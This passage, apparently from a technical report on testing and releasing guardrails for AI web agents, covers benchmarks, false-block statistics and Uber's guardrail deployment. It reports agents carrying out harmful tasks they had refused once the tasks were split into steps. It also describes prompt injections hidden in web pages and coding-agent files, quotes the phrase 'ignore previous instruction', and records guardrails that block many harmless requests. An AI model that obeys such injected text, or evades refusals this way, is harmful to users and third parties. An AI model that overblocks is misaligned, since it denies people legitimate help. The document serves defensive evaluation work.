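| Overt harm | A request to send someone threats | Whether the checks catch the clearest cases |
| Harm in plain words | Request (b) | Whether they judge purpose or only vocabulary |
| Harm spread over steps | Separate requests for an address, new accounts and a message | Whether they use the conversation and the trajectory |
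| Harmless look-alikes | Request (d) | False blocks among the people most likely to suffer from them |
| Ordinary traffic | Hotel searches and shoe purchases | The false-block rate that most users will experience |

Request (c) needs separate test cases where the question is neutral and only the answer is harmful. Testers can write these answers for the exchange check in the first round, then let the agent produce its own answers in the third round.

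Testing a service only on overt harm would overstate its safety. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for web agents, has 250 harmful tasks that all state their purpose openly. Tur and colleagues acknowledge that a good classifier could intercept such requests before they reached the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused 49 of the tasks, but it carried out all 49 when a person gave it the steps one at a time, with an average of 1.26 attempts per task. AgentHazard, described earlier, also spreads harm over several steps, in computing tasks.

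The look-alikes should vary the person asking as well as the request. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks with different introductions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored an average of 59.5% with no introduction and 50.7% when the user first described an ordinary job and hobbies. Adding the sentence "I have a mental health condition" reduced the score to 44.6%. Across models, that sentence had a modest effect that was not always statistically reliable. Still, a woman in (d)'s position may well mention that she is frightened or unwell, so some versions of her request should too.

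Ordinary traffic should be a random sample of real requests, or of requests from trial users if the service has not launched. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a sample of 3,000 would include about three. To count false blocks, reviewers need to read only the blocked requests.

### How many harmless cases a test needs

Suppose the service runs n harmless requests and blocks none of them. If the true false-block rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

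(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The last column applies each bound to the example service's 999,000 harmless requests a day.

| Harmless cases, none blocked | Upper bound on the false-block rate | False blocks a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | about 200 |

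The whole service was allowed to disrupt 1,000 harmless tasks a day, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 3,000 test cases with no false blocks. The request check's share of the limit was 200 a day, which takes 15,000 cases to confirm, again with no false blocks. A single false block raises the upper bound on the false-block rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases, so the test of the whole service would then need about 4,700 cases.

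The rule of three also applies to attacks. None of the 140 attacks in Saban's main result succeeded, and the paper gives an upper bound of 2.60% on the success rate. The rule gives 2.1% because it allows a 5% chance of error on one side, while Saban's two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side. In one group of 40 attacks, only 28 were on tasks that the agent could complete without interference. Counting only those 28 raises the rule's bound for the group from 7.5% to about 11%.

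The rule applies only if the cases are independent and resemble live traffic. Three thousand rewordings of 100 requests provide much less evidence than 3,000 different requests.

The test set can include fewer look-alikes (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) than ordinary requests such as hotel searches, because a service can accept a higher false-block rate on look-alikes. If the service blocks none of 300 look-alikes, that rate is probably below 1%. Harmful cases need a separate count for each kind of harm, because testing on many scams reveals little about how well the service blocks harassment.

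### Harmless pairs in WebTrap Farm

An agent can look safe just because it is bad at using websites. If it fails to post an abusive message because it can't find the "Post" button, a simple test counts that as safe behavior. *Harness Matters* introduces WebTrap Farm, a benchmark that corrects for this by pairing every attack with a matching harmless task.

In 160 of the benchmark's 505 attack tasks, the user asks for something harmful. Wu and colleagues wrote eight requests for each of five aims (bias, misinformation, cybercrime, illegal activity and abuse), then worded each request in four ways, such as a direct demand or a role play. The 160 tasks therefore contain 40 distinct requests. If a check caught all 160, the 3/n rule would put the miss rate below 1.9%, but counting only the 40 distinct requests as independent cases raises that limit to 7.5%.

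In the other 345 tasks, the danger comes from the website. Of these, 158 use prompt injections, in places such as visible form text, hidden text and links. The other 187 use deceptive designs, including pop-ups, advertisements, extra form fields and pre-ticked boxes. Both are designed to make the agent disclose sensitive information, download a suspicious file or grant a permission such as camera access.

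The harmless twin keeps the same page and the same clicks. If the attack asks for a biased forum post, the twin asks for a positive one. The pair has three possible outcomes:

- The agent carries out the unsafe action, which counts as an attack success.
- It does not carry out the unsafe action but completes the harmless twin, which counts as a defence.
- It fails at both, which counts as a lack of ability and drops out of the calculation.

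attack success rate = attack successes ÷ (attack successes + defences)

The correction matters most for weaker agents. Agent-E, an open-source harness, had an attack success rate of 20.2% after about 39% of its tasks were excluded because it lacked the ability to do them. Counting those tasks as safe would have lowered the rate to about 12%.

The method also has a bias in the other direction, so its attack success rates for weak agents may be somewhat too high. It counts every successful attack but counts a failed one only if the agent can complete the harmless twin. It also can't distinguish an agent that lacks the skill to complete the twin from one that refuses to. The example service should record these refusals separately, because they are false blocks.

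WebTrap Farm uses a script on each test page to log clicks, form entries, downloads and permission requests, so the same test works on a commercial agent whose internal records can't be inspected. For open-ended text, GPT-4o judges whether the agent did what the task describes. On a sample of 672 outputs, its judgments matched the human consensus 99.55% of the time.

### Attack success by harness and model

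Wu and colleagues ran six configurations of open-source harnesses, each with seven models. Overall, 32.55% of attacks succeeded. They also tested two commercial agents with the models those agents normally use.

| System | Harmful user requests | Prompt injection | Deceptive design | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 25.0% | 49.4% | 54.4% | 42.3% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 43.5% | 39.8% | 42.8% | 42.0% |
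| Browser Use (screenshots) | 21.2% | 40.6% | 36.2% | 34.1% |
| Browser Use (text) | 25.9% | 35.4% | 37.1% | 33.8% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 32.8% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 21.8% |
| Agent-E | 8.5% | 25.2% | 23.0% | 20.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | 9.6% | 16.7% | 22.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Computer Use | 1.5% | 14.3% | 25.5% | 15.1% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the commercial agents' lower attack success rates to stronger safeguards throughout the system, but the comparison does not separate the quality of each agent's harness from the model it ran on. The open-source figures are averages that include old models such as GPT-4o. When Skyvern 1.0 ran on Claude Opus 4.5, only 8.5% of attacks succeeded, fewer than against either commercial agent. The commercial agents ran on small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

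A regression that allowed for differences between tasks found statistically significant effects for the harness, the model and their combination. With about 21,000 attack runs, even small effects would be significant, so their size is more informative. With GPT-4o, Agent-E resisted 83.8% of attacks and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 42.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average across the harnesses, but in Agent-E it did worse than all six other models. Developers therefore can't assess a service by adding up separate scores for its model and harness. They have to test the pair they will run, and test again when they change either one.

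Skyvern 2.0 had the highest web task completion rate in the study, 85%, but also the second-highest attack success rate, after SeeAct. An agent that is good at completing tasks may also be good at completing harmful ones.

Some of the website tasks contained no hostile text, only an unsafe element such as a card-number field on a page that didn't need one. These often worked as well as explicit attacks. Against the text version of Browser Use, attacks succeeded 41.3% of the time in these deceptive-design tasks, compared with 36.3% in the rest. Wu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" sometimes alert the model. The example service's tests of the action check should include such pages.

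### Removing one stage at a time

Testers run the same cases with the full service and again with one stage switched off, because an overall score does not show which checks are worth keeping. The difference between the two scores is what that stage adds to the others.

If the two classifiers from the previous chapter make independent errors and each can block on its own, switching off the lightweight one would lose 45 catches a day and avoid 19,780 false blocks, about 440 for each lost catch. No one could have found this problem from the lightweight classifier's 90% recall alone.

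Removing one stage at a time can hide the value of a backup. If two checks catch the same 900 requests, those requests get through only when both checks are off. Testers should therefore also remove the two together.

Each test should change only one thing. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) compares agents with and without a method that adds a separate safety-reasoning step and makes refusal an available action. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks without the method and more than 90% with it, and both still completed at least 93% of harmless tasks. Because the method makes two changes at once, the comparison can't show how much each one contributed to the improvement.

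Wu and colleagues changed individual parts of three harnesses, using GPT-4o and samples of 100 attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that the altered stage stopped, excluding those an earlier stage had stopped.

| Change | Attacks | Stopped before the change | Stopped after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E interprets the user's intent with less detailed instructions | User | 75.6% | 53.9% |
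| Browser Use (screenshots) plans without warnings about risk | User | 73.9% | 43.5% |
| Agent-E plans without warnings about risk | User | 92.9% | 69.8% |
| Agent-E passes on the whole page without filtering it | Website | 56.9% | 50.7% |
| Skyvern 1.0 plans without a reminder of the user's goal | Website | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Agent-E's planner also receives the user's original words | Website | 19.4% | 43.6% |

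The evidence for keeping the planner tied to the user's goal is the most convincing, because removing a reminder of that goal weakened one harness and adding the user's words strengthened another, Agent-E. Agent-E divides its work between several models. One sometimes copied a page's hostile instruction into its summary, and the next treated the summary as an order. Giving the planner the user's words let it notice when the summary differed from what the user had asked for.

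The evidence for filtering pages is much weaker. The percentages are consistent with 41 of 72 attacks before the change and 36 of 71 after it, a difference of about five attacks. Filtering may still help, but this experiment is too small to show whether it does.

All six results concern a single stage, so a later stage may have stopped some of the attacks that got through. They also cover only attacks. More detailed instructions for interpreting intent might make the agent refuse more harmless requests, so the example service would have to measure those refusals in the same experiment.

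The evidence for other differences between the harnesses comes from comparing whole systems rather than changing one part. For example, harnesses that used fixed rules to convert planned actions into browser operations stopped no attacks at that step, while those that used a language model stopped about a quarter of the harmful user requests that reached it. The conference reviewers of *Harness Matters* pointed out that such comparisons are weaker evidence because the harnesses differ in many other ways. None of the fixed rules checked for safety, so this result doesn't show that a purpose-built action check would fail.

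### BrowserART, SafeArena and AgentHarm

WebTrap Farm builds on earlier benchmarks, which are still useful as ready-made sets of overtly harmful test cases. Their scores are hard to compare because the benchmarks measure different things.

BrowserART counts a harmful task against the agent as soon as the agent attempts it. It pairs each browser task with a similar chat request to test whether refusals learned in chat carry over to browsing. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests as a chatbot but attempted 74% of the browser tasks as an agent, so its refusals mostly did not carry over. For most models, giving the chatbot tools or a long web page to read first did not explain the gap. Kumar and colleagues suspect that developers had done too little safety training on agent tasks.

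The ability check required each agent to complete only ten harmless tasks, and ten successes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Newer models refuse far more harmful requests. Wu and colleagues tested 160 such requests on pages adapted from BrowserART. GPT-4o carried out 32% of them and GPT-5.2 carried out 5.5%. The tasks and scoring differ from the original BrowserART test, so the 32% is not evidence that GPT-4o itself improved.

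SafeArena also pairs harmful and safe tasks, 250 of each, on a forum, a shop, a code-hosting site and a shop-management system. Its normalised safety score is the percentage of an agent's completed safe tasks for which it does not complete the harmful counterpart. An agent that completes 80 safe tasks and 20 of their harmful counterparts scores 75%. In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.0% and GPT-4o scored 31.7%.

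SafeArena grades an agent's response to each harmful task at one of four levels: immediate refusal, later refusal, failed attempt and completion. Human raters found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 18.8% of a set of tasks immediately and another 45.1% only after it had started. A service should not treat immediate and later refusals as equally safe, because the agent may have sent a message before it stopped.

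The scoring method can change the result considerably. Tur and colleagues report, in different places, that GPT-4o completed 34.7% and 22.8% of the harmful tasks. The higher figure probably comes from a language-model judge and the lower from automatic checks of the site and the answer. Those checks can miss a harmful message if the agent posts it somewhere unexpected.

AgentHarm tests agents that use simulated tools, not websites. A language model scores each task against a list of requirements and can give partial credit. Yildirim ran AgentHarm's 176 tasks on models from late 2025, adding a simple jailbreak in one version.

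| Model | Harm score | Harm score with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.1% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.3% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 38.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 55.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score without the jailbreak, 5.5%. Developers also publish their own results. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives answer rates of 14% and 4% for two versions of the model, and its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes AgentHarm as part of the company's refusal tests. These answer rates don't belong in the table because they are not harm scores.

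Guardrails that do well on AgentHarm's harmful tasks may do so at the expense of the harmless ones. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports that every defence it tested raised refusals on harmless tasks, and that these refusals accounted for much of the lost performance. It proposes a single score that is high only if the agent completes harmless tasks and avoids harmful ones:

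combined score = 2 × B × (1 − H) / (B + 1 − H)

A single score that combines B, the score on harmless tasks, and H, the harm score, is convenient but can hide important differences. Calculated from Yildirim's figures, the combined scores are 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.73 for Claude Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2's harm score is nearly twice as high. The example service should publish both B and H.

### People who adapt

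A fixed test set contains one attempt per case, and the attempts don't change in response to earlier results. A person whose request fails can reword it, split it into parts or open another account. If a check misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and people who learn from each refusal may have a higher chance.

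In BrowserART, OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 13 of the 100 harmful tasks as originally worded. The total rose to 63 after people rewrote the tasks it had refused.

Published tests also lose value over time. Developers can train on the attacks or similar ones, and a good score then shows only that the old wording no longer works. The reviewers of *Harness Matters* raised this concern about WebTrap Farm, whose attacks are fixed. Wu and colleagues designed the benchmark so that others can add new attacks, but someone has to keep doing so.

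None of the attacks in Saban's 140 runs succeeded. They were handwritten imitations of methods that succeeded 42% to 98% of the time in earlier papers. Most of those papers used computer-optimised wording that was never released, often against models that are no longer available. Saban thinks the missing wording explains most of the gap. A small automated search also failed in another 100 runs, but it had at most five tries at each combination of task and attack. Saban does not claim that a more persistent attacker would fail.

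The same two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were much more vulnerable to attack outside the browser. When attackers hid instructions in the files that a coding agent loads, up to 100% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 and up to 79% against GPT-5.4. If the example service gave its agent a terminal, it could not rely on the browser results for terminal work.

The service should keep some test cases private and add a timed exercise in which people who did not build the checks try to defeat them. The useful results are how many attempts and hours the first success took, and whether the same method works on other tasks. Each successful attack becomes a new test case, which the service should score separately from the private set.

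## Releasing and revising the guardrail: Uber's account

Uber runs Persona Guardrail on several customer-facing agents. Pal and colleagues, who built it, describe how the company writes, tests, deploys and revises the rules for each agent. Much of this would also work for a web agent, although Uber's agents have narrower jobs.

### A written boundary for each agent

Most guardrails described so far check for harm. Persona Guardrail also checks whether a request is part of the agent's job. Pal and colleagues use the term "functional boundary" for the line between requests an agent should process and those it should reject. An operator can choose to reject harmless requests that are off topic, such as a request for medical advice from a ride-booking assistant.

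Uber describes kinds of request in plain language because nobody can list every acceptable sentence. One list contains permitted tasks and another contains banned ones, such as attempts to extract the agent's hidden instructions. A second pair of lists covers the agent's answers. Uber resolves any overlap between permitted and banned tasks before release so that the classifier doesn't receive conflicting rules. A general language model then applies the lists, and because they are ordinary text, the same model can serve many agents.

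Uber has a language model draft the list of permitted tasks from the agent's code, instructions and product requirements. The guardrail then runs on live traffic without blocking anything, and Uber extends the list to cover legitimate requests that the draft missed.

The first step would produce little for a web agent, because its tools of clicking, typing and navigating can serve almost any purpose. The example service's developers would instead have to start from the usage policy and the tasks they want to support.

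A narrow boundary can simplify hard decisions. If the service only booked travel, request (b) would be off topic, and the guardrail could refuse it without assessing the man's purpose. The woman's request in (d) would be off topic too, so the service should direct her to an organisation that can help. But the example service also offers research. Request (c) is research, and finding someone's address could be as well, so the service's permitted tasks would need to limit research about private people.

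### Permitted tasks against banned tasks

Pal and colleagues built PAGE to test such boundaries. This benchmark has 2,180 labelled messages for four imaginary agents that handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. The messages include user requests and agent answers, so PAGE tests both checks.

The main comparison used 2,000 messages, of which 1,004 were harmless and on topic. The guardrail should have blocked the other 996, of which about half were attacks and half were off topic. The hardest off-topic messages were valid requests for another agent, such as asking the travel agent to make a bank transfer.

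| Instructions given to the classifier | Attacks caught | Off-topic messages caught | Wrongly approved | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| Permitted tasks, first version | 96.8% | 83.3% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Permitted tasks, refined | 97.0% | 93.5% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Banned tasks only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Refined permitted tasks and banned tasks | 99.2% | 96.8% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

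"Wrongly approved" is the share of the 996 unacceptable messages that got through, and "wrongly blocked" is the share of the 1,004 acceptable messages that did not. The list of permitted tasks helped mainly with off-topic messages. The generic judge, which had only the general description, already caught most attacks.

The version given only banned tasks wrongly approved 488 messages, about 424 of which were off topic. Its list described attacks, not everything outside each agent's job. The 49.0% result therefore makes this version look worse than it is for a service meant mainly to prevent harm, though it still caught fewer attacks than the generic judge.

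PAGE also favours the permitted-task lists because Pal and colleagues based its labels on the same lists that they gave the classifier. The test therefore measures how well the classifier applies the lists, but not whether the lists are right. If a list omitted a task that customers need, the benchmark could count refusing that task as correct.

Using both lists caught 27 more of the 996 messages that should be blocked, but also blocked 46 more of the 1,004 harmless ones. The trade-off would be worse for the example service, because harmful requests make up far less of its traffic than the half in the benchmark. The same changes in the rates would mean about 27 more harmful requests caught each day and 46,000 more harmless ones blocked. Pal and colleagues conclude that the refined permitted-task list is the best configuration, but their production system also keeps a shared list of attacks.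 An operator that does the same should measure false blocks with both lists in use.

Pal and colleagues refined the permitted tasks by studying the first version's errors and rewording the descriptions. The 4.7% comes from the same messages that guided the revision, so it could be too favourable. They therefore repeated the test on separate halves of PAGE. The first version wrongly approved 11.0% of the messages it should have blocked in one half, and the refined version wrongly approved 4.8% in the other. This supports the claim that the guardrail improved, although about 17% of the main set's messages repeat another message, so some may have appeared in both halves.

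A second round of refinement, tested on thirds of the data, lowered wrong approvals from 5.1% to 2.7% but raised wrong blocks from 2.7% to 3.9%. Each third had only about 330 messages of each kind, so this means roughly eight fewer wrong approvals and four more wrong blocks. The evidence for the second round is therefore much weaker than for the first.

Another experiment used messages that combined valid and harmful requests, such as a booking request with an instruction to send data elsewhere. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. Blocking the whole message is safe, but it can also block a legitimate task. If a user asks for a hotel comparison and adds something off topic, a web agent could do the comparison and decline the rest.

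### Why the smallest model failed

Uber wanted 90% of guardrail calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models accessed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs could not meet this target consistently because of network and serving delays, so Pal and colleagues compared open models that Uber could run itself.

| Model | Harmless requests approved | Off-topic requests approved | Attacks approved | Median delay |
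|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |

The range for harmless requests covers three samples: the most frequent requests, a random selection and a larger set. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, was the fastest. It also approved fewer attacks than the model Uber chose, but only because it refused too many requests of every kind. It blocked 51% of the most frequent harmless requests, which a service most needs to get right. At this model's rates, the example service would refuse between 330,000 and 510,000 harmless requests a day.

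Pal and colleagues attribute the chosen model's better judgement to its capacity. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which gives it a large model's capacity at close to a small model's speed. Qwen2.5-3B may also have done worse because it belongs to an older generation, but Qwen3-8B is from the newer generation and still blocked 7% to 15% of harmless requests.

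The model Uber chose also approved the most attacks. Qwen3-VL-30B approved fewer than half as many and did nearly as well on harmless requests, but Uber rejected it because it took 55 milliseconds longer. That choice may be right for a chat assistant whose users expect an immediate reply. Nobody would notice the extra delay in a web task that lasts several minutes, so the example service should probably use the slower model for its request check.

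### Meeting the delay target

Three features keep the guardrail's calls fast. First, the model writes a single token, "allow" or "block". A language model generates text one token at a time, so shortening the verdict saves far more time than shortening the request would.

Second, Uber reuses work between calls. The instructions and policy text make up about 93% of the tokens the model processes, and they are the same for every request to a given agent. The serving system caches its results for that text, then processes only the new request or answer. It also sends each call to a machine that has already cached the relevant policy. The cache works only while the opening text stays identical, so a developer should put the fixed policy first and anything that varies at the end.

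The third is the length limit described earlier, which rejects 2.1% of prompts. Uber sets it at 4,096 tokens, and about 86% of its prompts have fewer than 1,000. Without the limit, a few very long prompts could delay everyone else's.

Pal and colleagues tested the result on one processor at between 5 and 50 calls a second. Ninety per cent of calls finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds, depending on the load, which was well within the target. The slowest 1% took at least 77 milliseconds at the lightest load and at least 104 at the heaviest. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application, so users would wait longer.

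The example service receives about 12 requests a second on average. Checking every request and every answer would take 23 calls a second, which one such processor could handle outside busy hours. Adding one check at each of nine steps would raise the load to about 127 calls a second, which would require at least three processors, plus more for peaks and breakdowns.

Page checks would also gain less from Uber's method. A web page can be much longer than the policy, so most of the text would be new on every call. Many ordinary pages would exceed a limit of 4,096 tokens and be rejected.

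A one-token verdict includes no explanation, and one written later may not describe what led to the verdict.

### From a draft to full enforcement

Uber never edits a policy that is in use. To change one, a developer copies it, revises the copy and submits the result as a candidate. The candidate is a fixed snapshot of the agent's four lists, and the same snapshot goes through every later step.

First the candidate has to pass tests on three sets of examples: clear cases that it must not get wrong, difficult attacks, and samples of real traffic. The examples that prompted a change cannot also be used to show that it works. When Uber divides examples between these two uses, it keeps similar messages together, as well as all messages from the same attack campaign. A separate program can suggest changes to a draft, but it cannot change labels or approve its own suggestions.

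Someone other than the person proposing the change must approve every activation. The candidate then runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, without blocking anything. If the results are acceptable, Uber lets it block requests in a limited rollout before extending it to all of the agent's traffic. If something goes wrong, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot.

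Shadow running can reveal faults that prepared tests miss. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that flags repeated boilerplate as a possible sign of made-up content. On its first day with production data, it flagged a star-rating field that legitimately appeared in about ten sources. The developers corrected the rule the same day, before it could affect anything, and then recorded 26 days without a flag. This suggests that the monitor raises few false alarms, but doesn't show whether it can catch a real problem.

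*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured the benefit in repeated tests of upgrades to embodied agents, such as robots. About 60% of the faults it detected appeared in isolated tests, and the other 40% only in shadow running. Some of these involved unstable retries, which depended on live timing. The share would differ for a web guardrail, but similar faults could occur, such as a check that times out only under heavy traffic.

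*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which describes a company gateway for language models, warns that a newly enforced usage rule also counts what people have already used. If the example service introduced a limit of three new email accounts a week, someone who had already used the agent to open four that week would be blocked as soon as the rule took effect. Shadow mode would show the service how many people the rule would block in this way.

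But operators can't learn from shadow mode how people respond to a block, such as whether harmless users give up or harmful ones reword their requests. They can first observe this in the limited rollout, where they should look at abandoned tasks and repeated attempts as well as the number of blocks.

Uber distributes a new policy as configuration, so it can change one agent's rules without reinstalling the shared software. But all agents share a classifier and a central list of attacks. A new version of the classifier would affect every agent, and a bad entry in the list could cause false blocks across the company, so each needs its own staged release.

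### Disagreement is not an error rate

Disagreements between the candidate and active policies are the easiest thing to count during a shadow run. Pal and colleagues warn against treating the disagreement rate as an error rate, because the active policy can also be wrong.

Suppose the two policies judge 100,000 requests and disagree on 1,000. Each policy either allows or blocks a request, so exactly one is right whenever they disagree. If reviewers find that the candidate is right in 700 cases and the active policy in 300, the candidate makes 400 fewer errors, which lowers the error rate by 0.4 percentage points.

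The reviewers still don't know how many errors either policy makes in total. Both could be wrong on 50 of the remaining 99,000 requests or on 5,000. If they were built from similar lists, they may well share mistakes, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that they were right.

The total can also hide a large drop in recall. At the example service's base rate, about 100 of the 100,000 requests would be harmful. If the candidate's 300 errors included 30 harmful requests that the active policy had blocked, and its 700 improvements were all on harmless requests, its recall would be 30 percentage points lower than the active policy's, even though it made fewer errors overall. The service therefore has to count missed harmful requests and false blocks separately.

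Uber estimates actual error rates using a stronger judge model that receives the boundary and the interaction but not the guardrail's verdict. People then review the cases where the judge and the guardrail disagree, along with a sample where they agree, because only that sample can reveal errors that both models share.

### What Uber's results cover

Pal and colleagues report that, on live traffic, the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of those it should stop. These are Uber's own figures, and the paper doesn't give the number of cases behind them or separate results for each agent. Wrongly blocking 1% of legitimate requests would be too many for the example service, because it would block almost 10,000 harmless requests a day.

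The public benchmark isn't enough to answer this question, since most of PAGE is synthetic. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 972 of its messages, and templates produced another 582, including many attacks that Claude had refused to write. The rate of false blocks also varied between the imaginary agents, from 0.8% for travel to 6.4% for banking with the refined permitted tasks.

In another test, attacking models received different amounts of information about the guardrail and could retry after a failure. The exact wording of the permitted tasks helped them most, but the guardrail still blocked more than 85% of attacks by the most capable model. In the other conditions, it blocked at least 90%. The attacking models refused to write 17% to 71% of first attempts, so an attacker that refused less often might have done better.

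Uber's guardrail judges one request or answer at a time. It does not detect a harmful purpose spread over a conversation or check intermediate actions. Pal and colleagues plan to add both abilities. Microsoft offers checks on tool calls and tool responses as well as on the user's input and the final output, although the two tool checks are still in preview.

The release method applies to other services better than the error rates do, because it does not depend on how narrow an agent's job is. A broad service will still have more exceptions for people to review. Sangfor, a security company, found that this human work can limit how quickly it handles new threats. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that the company's partly automated system dealt with 14 of 15 new kinds of threat between April and June 2026. It failed twice on the other one, an attack in a language with little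 training data, and people took over. The system's monthly rate was only modestly higher than that of staff, who had previously handled three or four at most. The rate is now limited by how quickly threats appear and pass release review.

### When a check stops working

Every operator must decide whether to block traffic or let it through when a check fails to complete, and commercial products make different choices. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the Azure OpenAI filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The response differs from a normal success only by an error entry in the filter results. A harness that looks only for a "blocked" label would therefore treat an unchecked answer as safe.

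Google products that use the same checking service, Model Armor, can respond differently when it fails. Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* says that an administrator can choose whether a failure blocks interactions or lets them continue unchecked. If an API request leaves the setting out, failures block all interactions. But Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes an integration that skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an error or isn't available in the region. A company using both products cannot assume that one setting covers them.

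A check that fails open gives harmful users a reason to overload it. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the check protects. If an output check fails, the service can hold a finished answer for a few minutes with little loss. An action check should fail closed before a payment or message, since the harness can keep the page open while it retries. The service should tell the user that it has a technical problem, because a refusal would wrongly suggest that the request broke a rule.

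The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* keeps using its last valid policy if a new one fails to load. If it has never loaded a valid policy, it serves no requests. It also shows administrators which version they have saved and which is in force. Otherwise, someone could fix a bad rule, see the correction on the screen and not realise that the old rule was still blocking people.

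### What to keep in the logs

For every interaction, Uber records the decision, the agent, the policy version, the delay and the final outcome. The policy version helps explain why identical requests can get different verdicts a day apart. Uber leaves the text of requests and answers out of its routine measurements. When it keeps such text to investigate faults, it takes a sample, removes sensitive details, restricts access and sets a deletion date.

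Google Cloud also advises against the full logging option for Gemini Enterprise, because staff with permission to view private logs could read sensitive data. Its audit logs record verdicts but not the user's request or the answer, so operators can use them to notice a rise in blocks but not to judge whether a particular block was right.

Keeping the text has risks for people who did nothing wrong, because an automated flag can be mistaken. Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for up to two years, and safety scores for up to seven, when its automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy. If a service with the same rule wrongly flagged request (d), it could keep the woman's account of being followed for two years.

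A web agent's logs are more sensitive than a chat service's because a trajectory can contain screenshots of an inbox, a home address or a stranger's profile. The example service could keep verdicts and policy versions for all tasks, but full trajectories only for blocked tasks, and only until the appeal period ends. A confirmed violation would justify keeping the trajectory longer.

### Appeals by blocked users

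*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, June 2026) reported that Anthropic would start telling users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. Users can challenge such a decision only if they know about it. A silent downgrade is especially confusing in a web agent, because the user may blame the website or assume the task is impossible.

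A useful notice gives the general reason, lists anything the agent has already done and explains how to appeal. It should not quote the rule, because the exact wording helped attackers most in Uber's test.

Published appeal figures cover banned accounts, not single blocked requests. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024. About 4% of appeals succeeded, and 0.14% of bans were reversed. Neither percentage measures the share of bans that were wrong. Many people never appeal, some because they know they broke the rules and others because they give up, and reviewers can uphold mistaken bans.

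The number of appeals can grow quickly. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). At the 2025 appeal rate, that would have led to almost 580,000 appeals in six months. The true number could be far lower if many of the banned accounts were automated, but a growing service cannot assume that its review team will keep up.

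For a single blocked task such as (d), speed matters more than a formal procedure. The service could let the woman add a sentence of explanation, then send the case straight to its most thorough classifier, and to a person if the task is still blocked. The man in (b) could lie in his explanation, so the second check should also use the account's record and the proposed actions.

Successful appeals also show which rules need changing, but they come only from people who complained. The service should use appeals to find mistakes, and review a random sample of blocks to measure how common those mistakes are.

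The woman in (b) cannot appeal, because she has no account and never receives a notice. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes combining automated detection with user reports. A web-agent service needs a reporting form that people can use without an account, and logs detailed enough to identify the task that sent her the message.
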